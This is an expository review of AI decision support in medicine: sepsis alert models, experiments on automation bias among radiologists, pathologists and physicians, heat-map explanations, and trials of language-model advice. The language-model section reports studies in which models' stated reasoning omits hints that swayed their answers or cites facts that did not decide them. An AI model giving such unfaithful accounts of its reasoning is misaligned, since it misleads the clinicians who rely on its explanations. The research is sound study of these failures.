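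In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. For each system, they found the score at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
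| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Flagged patients per true case | 7.7 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site. With version 1 set to catch the same 60%, only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Version 2 was less readable but clearly more useful here, although the improvement may have come as much from better inputs, a better definition of sepsis and local adjustment as from the decision trees. Nurses probably lost little, since they worked from a score with both versions.

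The scores are hard to interpret without local data. With these thresholds, a score of 20 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not at the other three. A nurse who moved from Michigan to Emory would have to relearn how to interpret the score.

Even specificity can mislead her. MetroHealth had the highest specificity, but a flagged patient there was less likely to have sepsis than one in Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. Among 10,000 visits at MetroHealth, about 180 patients would have sepsis, and the model would flag 108 of them, along with about 390 of the 9,820 others. Among 10,000 visits in Oregon, it would flag 384 of 640 septic patients and about 1,120 of the 9,360 others. That is 3.6 false alarms for each septic patient flagged at MetroHealth and 2.9 in Oregon.

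The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, and excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis by then. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of all cases.

A nurse may also want to know whether the patient is likely to develop sepsis soon. The program updates its scores every 15 minutes, so Wong and colleagues checked whether sepsis followed each one within four hours. Only one in every 24 to 69 scores above the threshold was followed by sepsis in that time. A nurse who checked a patient because of such a score would almost always find nothing, and she would be correct to think that sepsis was unlikely in the next few hours.

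The study found that, in the cases version 2 caught, the median alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians had recognised sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics. Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals validate the model on their own patients and silence repeated alerts.

### Confirm, dismiss or wait

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) is a learned model developed at Johns Hopkins University. When it issues an alert, it prompts the doctor to confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information is available (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022, *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*).

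The alert page also lists the measurements the model used, with stars beside the most important ones. To choose which to star, the program replaces each of the patient's values with the average for all patients and measures how much the predicted risk changes. If replacing a lactate level of 4 with the average makes the risk drop sharply, lactate gets a star. This after-the-fact explanation can direct a nurse to a value worth checking, but it may miss values that matter only in combination.

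Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS produced 31,591 alerts. Clinicians recorded an evaluation for 89% of them and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated, so they were not approving every alert. However, these figures do not show whether the clinicians rejected the right ones. If a doctor wrongly confirmed sepsis because the program had suggested it, her mistake would count in the model's favour.

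A companion study by Adams and others covered more than 590,000 patient visits. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. This is encouraging, but clinicians decided which alerts to act on. They may have responded fastest to patients with obvious, treatable infections and more slowly to patients with confusing symptoms, who might have done worse anyway.

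### Trust without understanding the model

Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and 7 nurses who had used TREWS at one of the hospitals for at least six months. None fully understood how the model worked. Some thought it checked whether measurements crossed fixed thresholds, like the rule-based alert it had replaced. Everyone still preferred TREWS to that alert, which one doctor called "irritating" because it kept prompting him to reorder a lactate test.

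These clinicians did not think understanding the model's logic in a particular case would change their decisions. They trusted it because they had seen it work, because colleagues recommended it, or because they knew how researchers had tested it. One emergency doctor wanted to know whether the patients in those tests resembled his own. Few had time to explore the details on the alert page, including which measurements mattered.

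The clinicians did want to see evidence of illness in the patient, so at their request the developers had made TREWS wait for a sign of organ trouble before alerting. This reduced the advance warning, but it let a doctor go to the bedside and verify what the program had found. The Pennsylvania model often sent alerts before there was anything to verify, which may explain some of the difference in how clinicians responded.

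The interviews cannot show that reasons are useless. People may be wrong about what affects their decisions, and clinicians who trust a program without understanding it could be relying on it too much. Several interviewees feared that colleagues would stop assessing patients for themselves. The sample was small and came from one hospital, and the research team included the system's developers.

Sepsis Watch, another learned system, places a nurse between the model and the doctor. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* describes how rapid response nurses monitored the model's output, which the designers had reduced to three coloured risk levels, and discussed their assessment with emergency physicians. The physician could then question a nurse who had looked at the case, although neither could get an explanation from the model.

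When Henry and colleagues asked what would persuade clinicians to act on an alert before symptoms appeared, some mentioned clinical trials. Others said they would need to see cases in which someone had dismissed an alert and the patient turned out to have sepsis. A hospital that records every dismissal could find those cases and send them to the doctors concerned, along with the dismissals that proved right. Each doctor would then have some idea of how good her overrides were, which she can't learn from the model's score or a list of starred measurements.

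## Physicians given wrong advice by learned models

A doctor who dismisses an alert has to wait for the patient's outcome to learn whether she was right, and sometimes the outcome doesn't show it. Experimenters can avoid the wait by choosing cases with known answers and giving doctors wrong advice on some of them. Several groups have done this with doctors who believed the advice came from AI.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

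Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with a purported AI system that suggested a BI-RADS category for each one. BI-RADS is the standard scale for breast images and helps doctors choose the next step in care. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

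| Readers | Average experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from the publisher's press release, RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), and the years of experience come from a trade report, AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023).

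Inexperienced readers rejected about 20% of the right suggestions and corrected about 20% of the wrong ones, so their disagreements did little to separate good advice from bad. They may also have rejected other wrong suggestions but picked another wrong category. Very experienced readers rejected 18% of the right suggestions and corrected 46% of the wrong ones. Even so, someone who followed every suggestion on the last 40 mammograms would have got 28 right. At the rates in the table, very experienced readers would get 28 or 29 right and inexperienced readers about 25.

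The readers never saw the mammograms without advice, so the study cannot show how many they would have read correctly alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the system was simulated and the study measured how readers respond to advice they think comes from AI.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a newer experiment with a commercial program, which Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham published in July 2026. Ten readers interpreted mammograms without the program, then again six weeks later with it. The program marked suspicious regions and gave each a score out of 100. The final analysis covered 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the program had missed and 14 normal mammograms that it had wrongly marked.

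For cancers the program missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the program to 39% with it. Eye tracking recorded slightly fewer fixations on these cases, 0.44 a second instead of 0.47. This change is small compared with the 32-point drop in sensitivity, so some readers may have looked at the cancer without reporting it. However, an average over the whole case could hide a larger change around the tumour.

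False marks did less harm. On the wrongly marked mammograms, readers' specificity rose from 21% without the program to 39% with it. One normal mammogram had three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers flagged something on it when working alone, but only two did with the program, and the low scores may have reassured them.

False alarms can mislead inexperienced doctors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), Kim, Schramm and colleagues had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without a commercial program that looks for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. The program raised a false alarm on ten of the scans. Without the program, the three inexperienced readers were certain there was no aneurysm in 19 of their 30 ratings of these sites. With it, they were certain in only 7, and they recommended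 a follow-up MRI 21 times instead of 9. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 ratings both times. The program also helped the inexperienced readers, increasing the share of real aneurysms they found from 69% to 100%.

Two of the radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled by possible legal consequences to follow up the program's findings even when they doubted them. Another said that such findings unsettle referring physicians, so a radiologist who disagrees with the program has to justify the disagreement. These doctors might recognise a false alarm and act on it anyway, much as Woods had feared when he described users who had the authority to override a machine but good reasons not to use it.

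Experience seems to protect readers in these studies, but each study had only a handful of very experienced readers. However, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites an older study of computer-aided detection, by Povyakalo and others, in which the program raised the sensitivity of the least discriminating readers by 1.6 percentage points but lowered that of the six most discriminating, who had more correct judgements to lose, by 14.5 points.

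### The same advice from a machine or a colleague

Doctors may have followed this advice because it came from a machine, or simply because someone had suggested an answer. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) separated these explanations. They showed 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with a short case description and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had written all the advice, but some participants read that it came from an AI system and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Each doctor got accurate advice for six randomly chosen cases and inaccurate advice for the other two.

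Both groups diagnosed far fewer cases correctly when the advice was wrong, and the label made no significant difference to their accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from AI, but they were just as likely to be misled by it. A hospital that asks its doctors whether they trust a program may therefore learn little about whether they follow its advice.

Gaube and colleagues suspect that the timing of the advice matters. Physicians normally look at a case themselves before asking a colleague, but in the experiment they had the advice from the start, which may have led them to look for signs that confirmed it. Wrong advice did particular damage in two cases where the problem lay behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where readers often miss abnormalities.

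The researchers also concluded that some doctors are consistently susceptible to bad advice:

| | Wrong on both inaccurate cases | Right on both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radiologists | 27.5% | 28.3% |
| Internal and emergency doctors | 41.7% | 17.3% |

The remaining doctors must have got one of their two cases right, so radiologists caught about half of the errors and the other doctors about 38%. But if every radiologist had the same 50% chance of catching each error, 25% would miss both and 25% would catch both, which is only slightly below the observed figures. Two cases per doctor are too few to show that radiologists differ in how readily they accept wrong advice, and a hospital could not use such a test to decide whom to train.

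### Learning from outcomes

Doctors might learn to distrust a faulty model by seeing what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) with 223 physicians in two online experiments. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician chose whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

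The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups. In the first experiment it helped, and in the second it did nothing. At the end, the physicians rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference that the drug made:

effectiveness = recovery rate with the drug − recovery rate without it

| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
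| --- | --- | --- |
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
| Physicians treated, "high sensitivity" | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| Physicians treated, "low sensitivity" | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Physicians' rating, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Physicians' rating, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |

The physicians mostly acted on the labels, which produced misleading evidence. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and 17 of the 30 others. At the programmed recovery rates, about 19 patients in the first group would recover and 14 in the second. A physician who counted recoveries under each label would conclude that the labels were right, but the gap arose because she had treated fewer of the second group. To see the error, she had to compare only the treated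 patients in each group. The wrong label also did harm, because the second group had about five fewer recoveries than if she had treated it as often as the first.

In the second experiment, about 21 of 30 patients would recover under either label, so the physicians could have found the error by counting recoveries. But they gave the drug to about twice as many "high sensitivity" patients as patients with the other label, so they would still have seen about twice as many recover after taking it. Their ratings for the "high sensitivity" group were close to 70 in both experiments, which was also the recovery rate among treated patients. The physicians may have paid little attention to the patients who recovered without treatment.

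The task was artificial, and the physicians had no knowledge of the disease to check the labels against. Nobody had told them whether the system was validated. Vinas and colleagues accept that following an established classification can be reasonable when a doctor has no other information. That could justify the first few treatment decisions, but it doesn't explain why physicians rated a useless drug as moderately effective after 60 patients.

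This is a problem for teaching sepsis doctors from the outcomes of their dismissals. A doctor who sees those outcomes one at a time may learn the wrong lesson, so the hospital should compare outcomes with and without the drug for her. The comparison also needs enough patients in both groups. A doctor who gives the drug to 27 of 30 patients with the same label sees what happens without it in only three.

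### Why the error rates range from 7% to 80%

In Dratsch's study, inexperienced radiologists chose the wrong category in 80% of the cases where the advice was wrong, while *Stuck on Suggestions* reports an automation bias rate of only 7% among pathology experts. Most of this gap comes from differences in how the researchers calculated the two rates.

The 28 experts estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. This percentage matters because some genetic tests are unreliable if the sample contains too few tumour cells, and the researchers used a threshold of 25%. Each expert assessed 20 images alone, then assessed them again at least two weeks later with a learned model's estimate. The researchers counted a case of automation bias when the expert's first estimate was on the correct side of the threshold, the model's was on the wrong side, and the expert then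 switched to the model's side. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, which are the wrong switches described earlier. But the 560 include all the assessments that could not have counted as automation bias because the model was right or the expert was wrong from the start.

Dratsch's figures can be put on roughly the same scale. The readers made some errors even when the suggestion was right, so those have to come off first. Only 30% of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, so the remainder has to shrink accordingly:

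| | Inexperienced radiologists | Very experienced radiologists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors when the suggestion was wrong | 80.2% | 54.5% |
| Errors when it was right | 20.3% | 17.7% |
| Difference | 59.9 points | 36.8 points |
| Extra errors as a share of all 40 readings | 18% | 11% |

More than half of the pathology experts had over 15 years of experience, so 11% is the fairer comparison with their 7%. Even the 11% is probably too high, because the correct suggestions may have helped the radiologists and made their ordinary error rate look lower than it was.

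Other differences could explain the rest of the gap. An expert who lowered her estimate from 60% to 40% because of the model was still above the threshold, so the researchers did not count the change. The pathology program also marked the cells it had detected, so experts could check them against the image. Dratsch's readers, by contrast, had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row.

The 7% may also include changes that the model did not cause. Estimating tumour cells by eye is known to be inconsistent, and an expert who repeated the task after two weeks without advice would sometimes give an estimate on the other side of 25%. The experiment had no control group without advice to measure how often this happens.

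On average, the experts' final estimates fell about halfway between their first estimates and the model's. An expert who first estimated 20% when the model estimated 40% would typically end up near 30%, on the other side of the threshold. Averaging two imperfect estimates is often sensible, and the experts were more accurate overall with the model. Without time pressure, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points.

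The experts had a ten-second limit on half of the images. They made 19 harmful switches with the limit and 19 without it, but the average error in those cases was 27.8 points with the limit and 19.4 without it. They also gave the model's estimate more weight when they had less time.

None of these rates includes cases in which doctors rejected correct advice, so a doctor who ignored every program would have an automation bias rate of zero. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's esophagus (a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer), found that examiners disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases.

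### Heat maps and feature scores

For models that read X-rays, the after-the-fact explanation is often a heat map. One common method calculates how much the model's score, S, would change if each pixel, xᵢ, became slightly brighter or darker:

importance of pixel i = |∂S / ∂xᵢ|

The program then colours the pixels with the highest values. These maps tend to be speckled, so a version called SmoothGrad adds random noise to several copies of the image and averages the resulting maps. Feature scores serve a similar purpose in models that use a list of measurements, as the stars in TREWS did for sepsis. Both methods show which inputs affected the model's output, but not whether they should have.

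*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heat maps help clinicians notice a biased model. The researchers recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants and showed them descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray. The clinicians had to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They assessed two patients without a model, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. A random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

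Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted areas of low bone density, which is common at that age but irrelevant to pneumonia. The error should have been easy to catch, since a clinician needed only to notice that the highlighted areas were bone, not lung.

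Without a model, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The predictions changed that as follows:

| | No heat map | Heat map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, and the improvement was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval: 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). Heat maps may have helped somewhat, but even at the favourable end of that interval, clinicians would have done better with no model.

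*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that explanations of a model's output cannot reassure a doctor that the output is right for an individual patient. A bright patch over the lung on a heat map may mean that the model responded to fluid, or to something irrelevant in the same place. The doctor has to guess which, and will tend to assume that the model responded to what she would have looked for herself. The paper recommends that hospitals rely on thorough testing of the model instead.

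Explanations might persuade doctors to accept more of the advice that is right, but there is little evidence that they help. The endoscopy study suggests explainable systems because experienced examiners were especially reluctant to trust the program. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad map. The gain from adding the map was not significant. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

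Heat maps may be more useful for auditing, as Caruana's readable curves seemed to be. Someone who looked at a few hundred maps and kept seeing highlighted bone would have good reason to suspect the model.

These experiments don't show whether opacity caused the results, because none of them gave another group of doctors the same wrong advice from a rule-based program with its rules on display. Clinicians' accuracy fell by 11 points with the biased model in Jabbour's study, and residents' accuracy fell by 9 points with a wrong computer reading in the older ECG experiment by Tsai and colleagues. The tasks and the doctors were too different to compare these figures directly, but the results give no sign that errors from learned models mislead doctors far more than errors from older programs.

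Opacity can also make doctors less willing to follow advice. In interviews for *Nothing works without the doctor*, physicians who had used an experimental decision support system said they often relied on their own assessment instead when they could no longer follow the reasoning behind a recommendation. Doing so protects patients from wrong recommendations, but they also miss the benefit of correct ones.

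### Reducing over-reliance

Many of the physicians in those interviews preferred to complete their own assessment before looking at the recommendation, and then used that assessment to question it. Hospitals could require this order, as ONCOCIN's critiquing version did. People who decide first can still benefit from advice. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten radiology residents read mammograms alone and then reconsidered them with a program's output. They changed their category in only 9.7% of 2,230 readings, but their sensitivity for suspicious findings, judged against an expert panel, rose from 72.0% to 82.3%.

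That study had no group that saw the program's output from the start, so it cannot show that deciding first prevented any errors. The other experiments don't show this either. The Nottingham readers had also assessed every mammogram without the program, but six weeks earlier, and the program still misled them. A first judgement probably has to be recent, and preferably written down, to protect much against wrong advice.

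Deciding before seeing the advice also takes time. In the aneurysm study, where Kim and colleagues told readers to look at the program's marks first, the average reading time fell from 179 seconds to 136. Radiologists would probably lose most of those 43 seconds if they had to read each scan before seeing the marks. Gaube and colleagues propose, but did not test, a milder version in which doctors get advice only when they ask for it.

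Another proposal, from Dratsch, is to show the model's uncertainty by displaying the probability of each output. Gaube and colleagues found that doctors were already less confident when their diagnoses were wrong, so a low score from the program might prompt them to check again. The normal mammogram with scores of 35, 35 and 10 is weak evidence that readers respond to such numbers.

But showing physicians a probability helps only if it is lower when the model is wrong. Jabbour's biased model gave patients over 80 a high likelihood of pneumonia whether they had it or not, so showing that likelihood would have made its errors more convincing. Developers can check that about 80% of patients with a score of 80% have the disease, but a model can pass this test overall and still fail it for older patients.

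Developers could also withhold predictions that are likely to be unreliable, for example when a patient differs greatly from those in the training data. None of these experiments tested this, but Jabbour's figures give an idea of what it might achieve. Suppose that 80 of 100 predictions resemble the standard model's and 20 resemble the biased model's, with no heat maps:

(80 × 2.9 − 20 × 11.3) / 100 = 0.06

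The model then adds practically nothing to the clinicians' accuracy. If a filter withheld half of the bad predictions and a tenth of the good ones, and the clinicians did as well on those cases as they do alone, the result would be:

(72 × 2.9 − 10 × 11.3) / 100 = 0.96

A gain of about one point is modest, but it comes from a filter that misses half of the bad predictions. Even such a filter is hard to build. One that looks for unusual patients, for example, would not have stopped the pneumonia errors, because people over 80 are common in hospitals.

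Clinicians also need to know when the program has withheld a prediction. The Nottingham readers missed more cancers when the program left them unmarked, and a radiologist could make the same mistake when a filter has removed the marks. The screen should therefore show that the program has made no assessment, so that nobody reads the absence of marks as a normal result.

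## Language models that give their reasons in prose

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a learned model that produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or word fragment. A doctor can describe a patient in ordinary English and get back a diagnosis with a paragraph of reasons. These reasons look far easier to check than a heat map or a score out of 100. She can also ask follow-up questions without learning any commands.

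MYCIN printed its reasons from a record of the rules it had run. A language model generates its reasons the same way it generates its answer, one word at a time, and nothing in that process checks the reasons against the calculation that produced the answer. The reasons may be accurate, but they may also omit what determined the answer or include facts that had no effect on it.

Developers train many newer models to write out their reasoning before answering. The model then works from that text as well as from the question, so the reasoning can influence the answer. But something in the question can still affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer, whether or not the answer is right.

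### Removing the stated reasons

One way to test faithfulness is to remove something the model cited and ask again. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 this way on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The models answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly. The researchers then removed the content of one reasoning step at a time from the question, and only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

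Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with six models and 150 questions. Each model cited five clinical concepts, and the researchers calculated:

faithfulness score = cited concepts whose removal changed the answer / all cited concepts

One question described a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, whose mother had taken lithium. GPT-4o-mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. Its answer stayed the same when the researchers removed the facial features or the mother's substance use, but changed when they removed the heart defect. The average score across all the questions and models was 23.3%.

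The other reasons may still have been real. A doctor might diagnose a heart attack from chest pain, an abnormal ECG and a raised blood marker, and make the same diagnosis from any two of them. Removing one finding would then not change the diagnosis, although all three were real reasons. An accurate rule trace could fail the test in the same way whenever two rules supported one conclusion. Such overlap might also explain why correct answers scored lower (21%) than incorrect ones (40%), since easy cases often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. Bolla and colleagues suspect instead that the models reached many correct answers by shortcuts and generated the justifications afterwards.

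The six models also changed their answers 22.5% of the time on average when Bolla and colleagues reworded the questions without removing any clinical details, almost as often as after a cited concept was removed. DeepSeek-R1, however, changed its answer after 33% of removals and only 14% of rewordings. MiniMax changed its answer about equally often after removals (13%) and rewordings (14%), so a changed answer from a model like MiniMax is very weak evidence that the missing concept mattered.

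### Hints that the model does not mention

Afolabi and colleagues got clearer results by adding a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to each question. When the hint pointed to a wrong option, Gemini chose that option 85% of the time, Claude 80% and ChatGPT 74%. Without hints, the models had got at most 14% of the questions wrong, so the hint must have caused most of these errors. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of the wrong-hint cases, and the other two models' explanations almost never did.

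Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 models hints on 498 general and scientific questions. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. A keyword search found mentions in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a doctor who sees only the final answer would miss most of them.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint that influenced the answer. That seems right, because an explanation can omit one influence and describe the others accurately. But the omitted influence may be the one a doctor most needs to know about. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, found no clinical study that compared a model's internal reasoning with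 the reasons it wrote.

### What a doctor can check

Suppose a 78-year-old woman has atrial fibrillation, and her doctor asks a language model whether to prescribe an anticoagulant. The model advises against it, citing her fall last month, her bleeding ulcer in 2019, and a guideline. Its answer does not mention a letter in her record in which a previous doctor called the drug too risky.

| Part of the case | What the doctor can check | What remains hidden |
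| --- | --- | --- |
| The fall | When and why she fell | Whether the advice would change without it |
| The ulcer | Whether it bled, and whether it healed | How much it counted against the risk of a stroke |
| The guideline | Whether it is current and supports the advice | Whether it affected the advice at all |
| The letter | Its contents, if she thinks of it | Whether it decided the matter |

If the record shows that the ulcer never bled, or if under the guideline a fall alone is no reason to withhold the drug, the doctor has good grounds to override the advice. Even if every fact and citation is correct, she still has to decide whether the risk of bleeding outweighs the risk of a stroke. In the readable pneumonia model, she could have seen how many points each finding added. The language model's paragraph gives no such figures, and if she asked for some, the model would generate them the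 same way it generated the paragraph.

She could delete the letter and ask again. If the answer changed, she would have reason to be suspicious, but Bolla's results suggest that she should first check whether a simple rewording also changes the answer.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) describes a physician who caught a checkable error. The program had claimed that a patient had a fever, and the physician objected that the case description did not mention one. The patient's temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual cut-off of 100.4°F. The program immediately agreed, but its reply did not show whether the error had affected its ranking of the possible diagnoses.

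### Trials with planted errors

In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) studied automation bias among physicians in Pakistan who used ChatGPT-4o. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training about AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore the program's recommendations. Half of the physicians got unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

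About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The results come from the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*:

| | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
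| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The middle column averages cases with and without planted errors. If physicians in that group did as well as the others on the three unmodified cases, they diagnosed about 62% of the flawed ones correctly (2 × 76.1 − 90.5 = 61.7). The training evidently did not stop the errors from doing harm, and without an untrained group the trial cannot show whether it reduced the harm. The trial also had no physicians working without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

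It also cannot show that the prose was the cause, because everyone who consulted the program got advice in the same form. Fluent, confident writing might make wrong advice more convincing, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial of cues meant to reduce automation bias. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three cases again contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher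 than those who did not (95% confidence interval: 1.4 to 13.9).

The cues helped them without revealing anything more about how ChatGPT had reached its advice. The trial tested both cues together, so either could have produced the improvement. The trial may also overstate how much the traffic light would help in practice, because other models can probably spot an error that a researcher has inserted more easily than one they would make themselves. In Bolla's study, pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, and some of those shared answers must have been wrong.

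### When the physician decides first

Everett and colleagues tested whether it matters if the physician or GPT-4 assesses a case first. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse a case, compare its analysis with the physician's, and comment on the differences. Seventy American physicians worked through up to six written cases. Some saw GPT-4's analysis before giving their own, while others answered first, using ordinary references, and could then revise their answers.

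| | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Physicians with ordinary references | 75% |
| Physicians first, then the program | 82% |
| Program first, then physicians | 85% |
| Program alone | 87% |

The 3-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. But physicians who saw the program's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second.

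This is weak evidence that seeing the advice first is safer, because the program usually gave good advice in these cases and physicians gained by staying close to it. Even if seeing the advice later made them better at rejecting bad advice, it might still lower their scores in a trial with so little of it.

Having physicians answer first made the program's influence visible. After they read its analysis, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. These counts leave out physicians who rightly ignored a bad suggestion, because their scores did not change. The 43 physicians in this group could challenge the advice in plain English, but 14 never asked the program a question. All 14 still changed some of their answers.

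This arrangement resembles critiquing in ONCOCIN, but it had the flaw that the physician's answers could influence the model's. ONCOCIN's rules produced the same plan whatever the physician had proposed, whereas the language model read the physician's answers before writing its own. Everett and colleagues had told the model to disregard those answers, but in a sample of 58 cases, its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician had gone first and in only 3% when the model had.

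A physician who sees her own diagnoses on the program's list may take this as independent confirmation when the program is partly repeating what she told it. Developers could avoid this by having the program analyse the case before it receives her diagnoses, and showing her the analysis only after she has given them.

### Good advice that clinicians did not follow

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a 2026 trial with real patients at 16 Kenyan clinics run by Penda Health. Clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, provide most of the care there. The researchers randomly assigned 103 of them to work with or without AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to review what the clinician enters in the record. The tool shows green for no problems, yellow for minor ones and red for critical ones, with written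 advice.

Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences among clinicians and clinics, the odds ratio was 0.77, which favours the program, but the 95% confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) includes 1, which would mean no effect. The clinicians with AI Consult wrote better notes, and reviewers more often found their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. However, the program let them copy its suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may come from the program's own text.

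A panel of family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice safe and appropriate in 918, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573, and not at all in 232. The panel considered only 284 of these responses justified.

At most 82 of the 716 unjustified responses involved neutral or unsafe advice, so at least 634 involved good advice. Even if clinicians fully followed the advice in 195 of those, they disregarded some or all of it without adequate justification in at least 439 others. The main problem with the red alerts was therefore under-reliance, whereas Qazi and colleagues had designed their trial to reveal over-reliance. Clinicians in Kenya had already recorded a diagnosis or plan when an alert appeared, which may have made them reluctant to change it. Some may also have had reasons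 they did not record, such as a patient being unable to afford a test.

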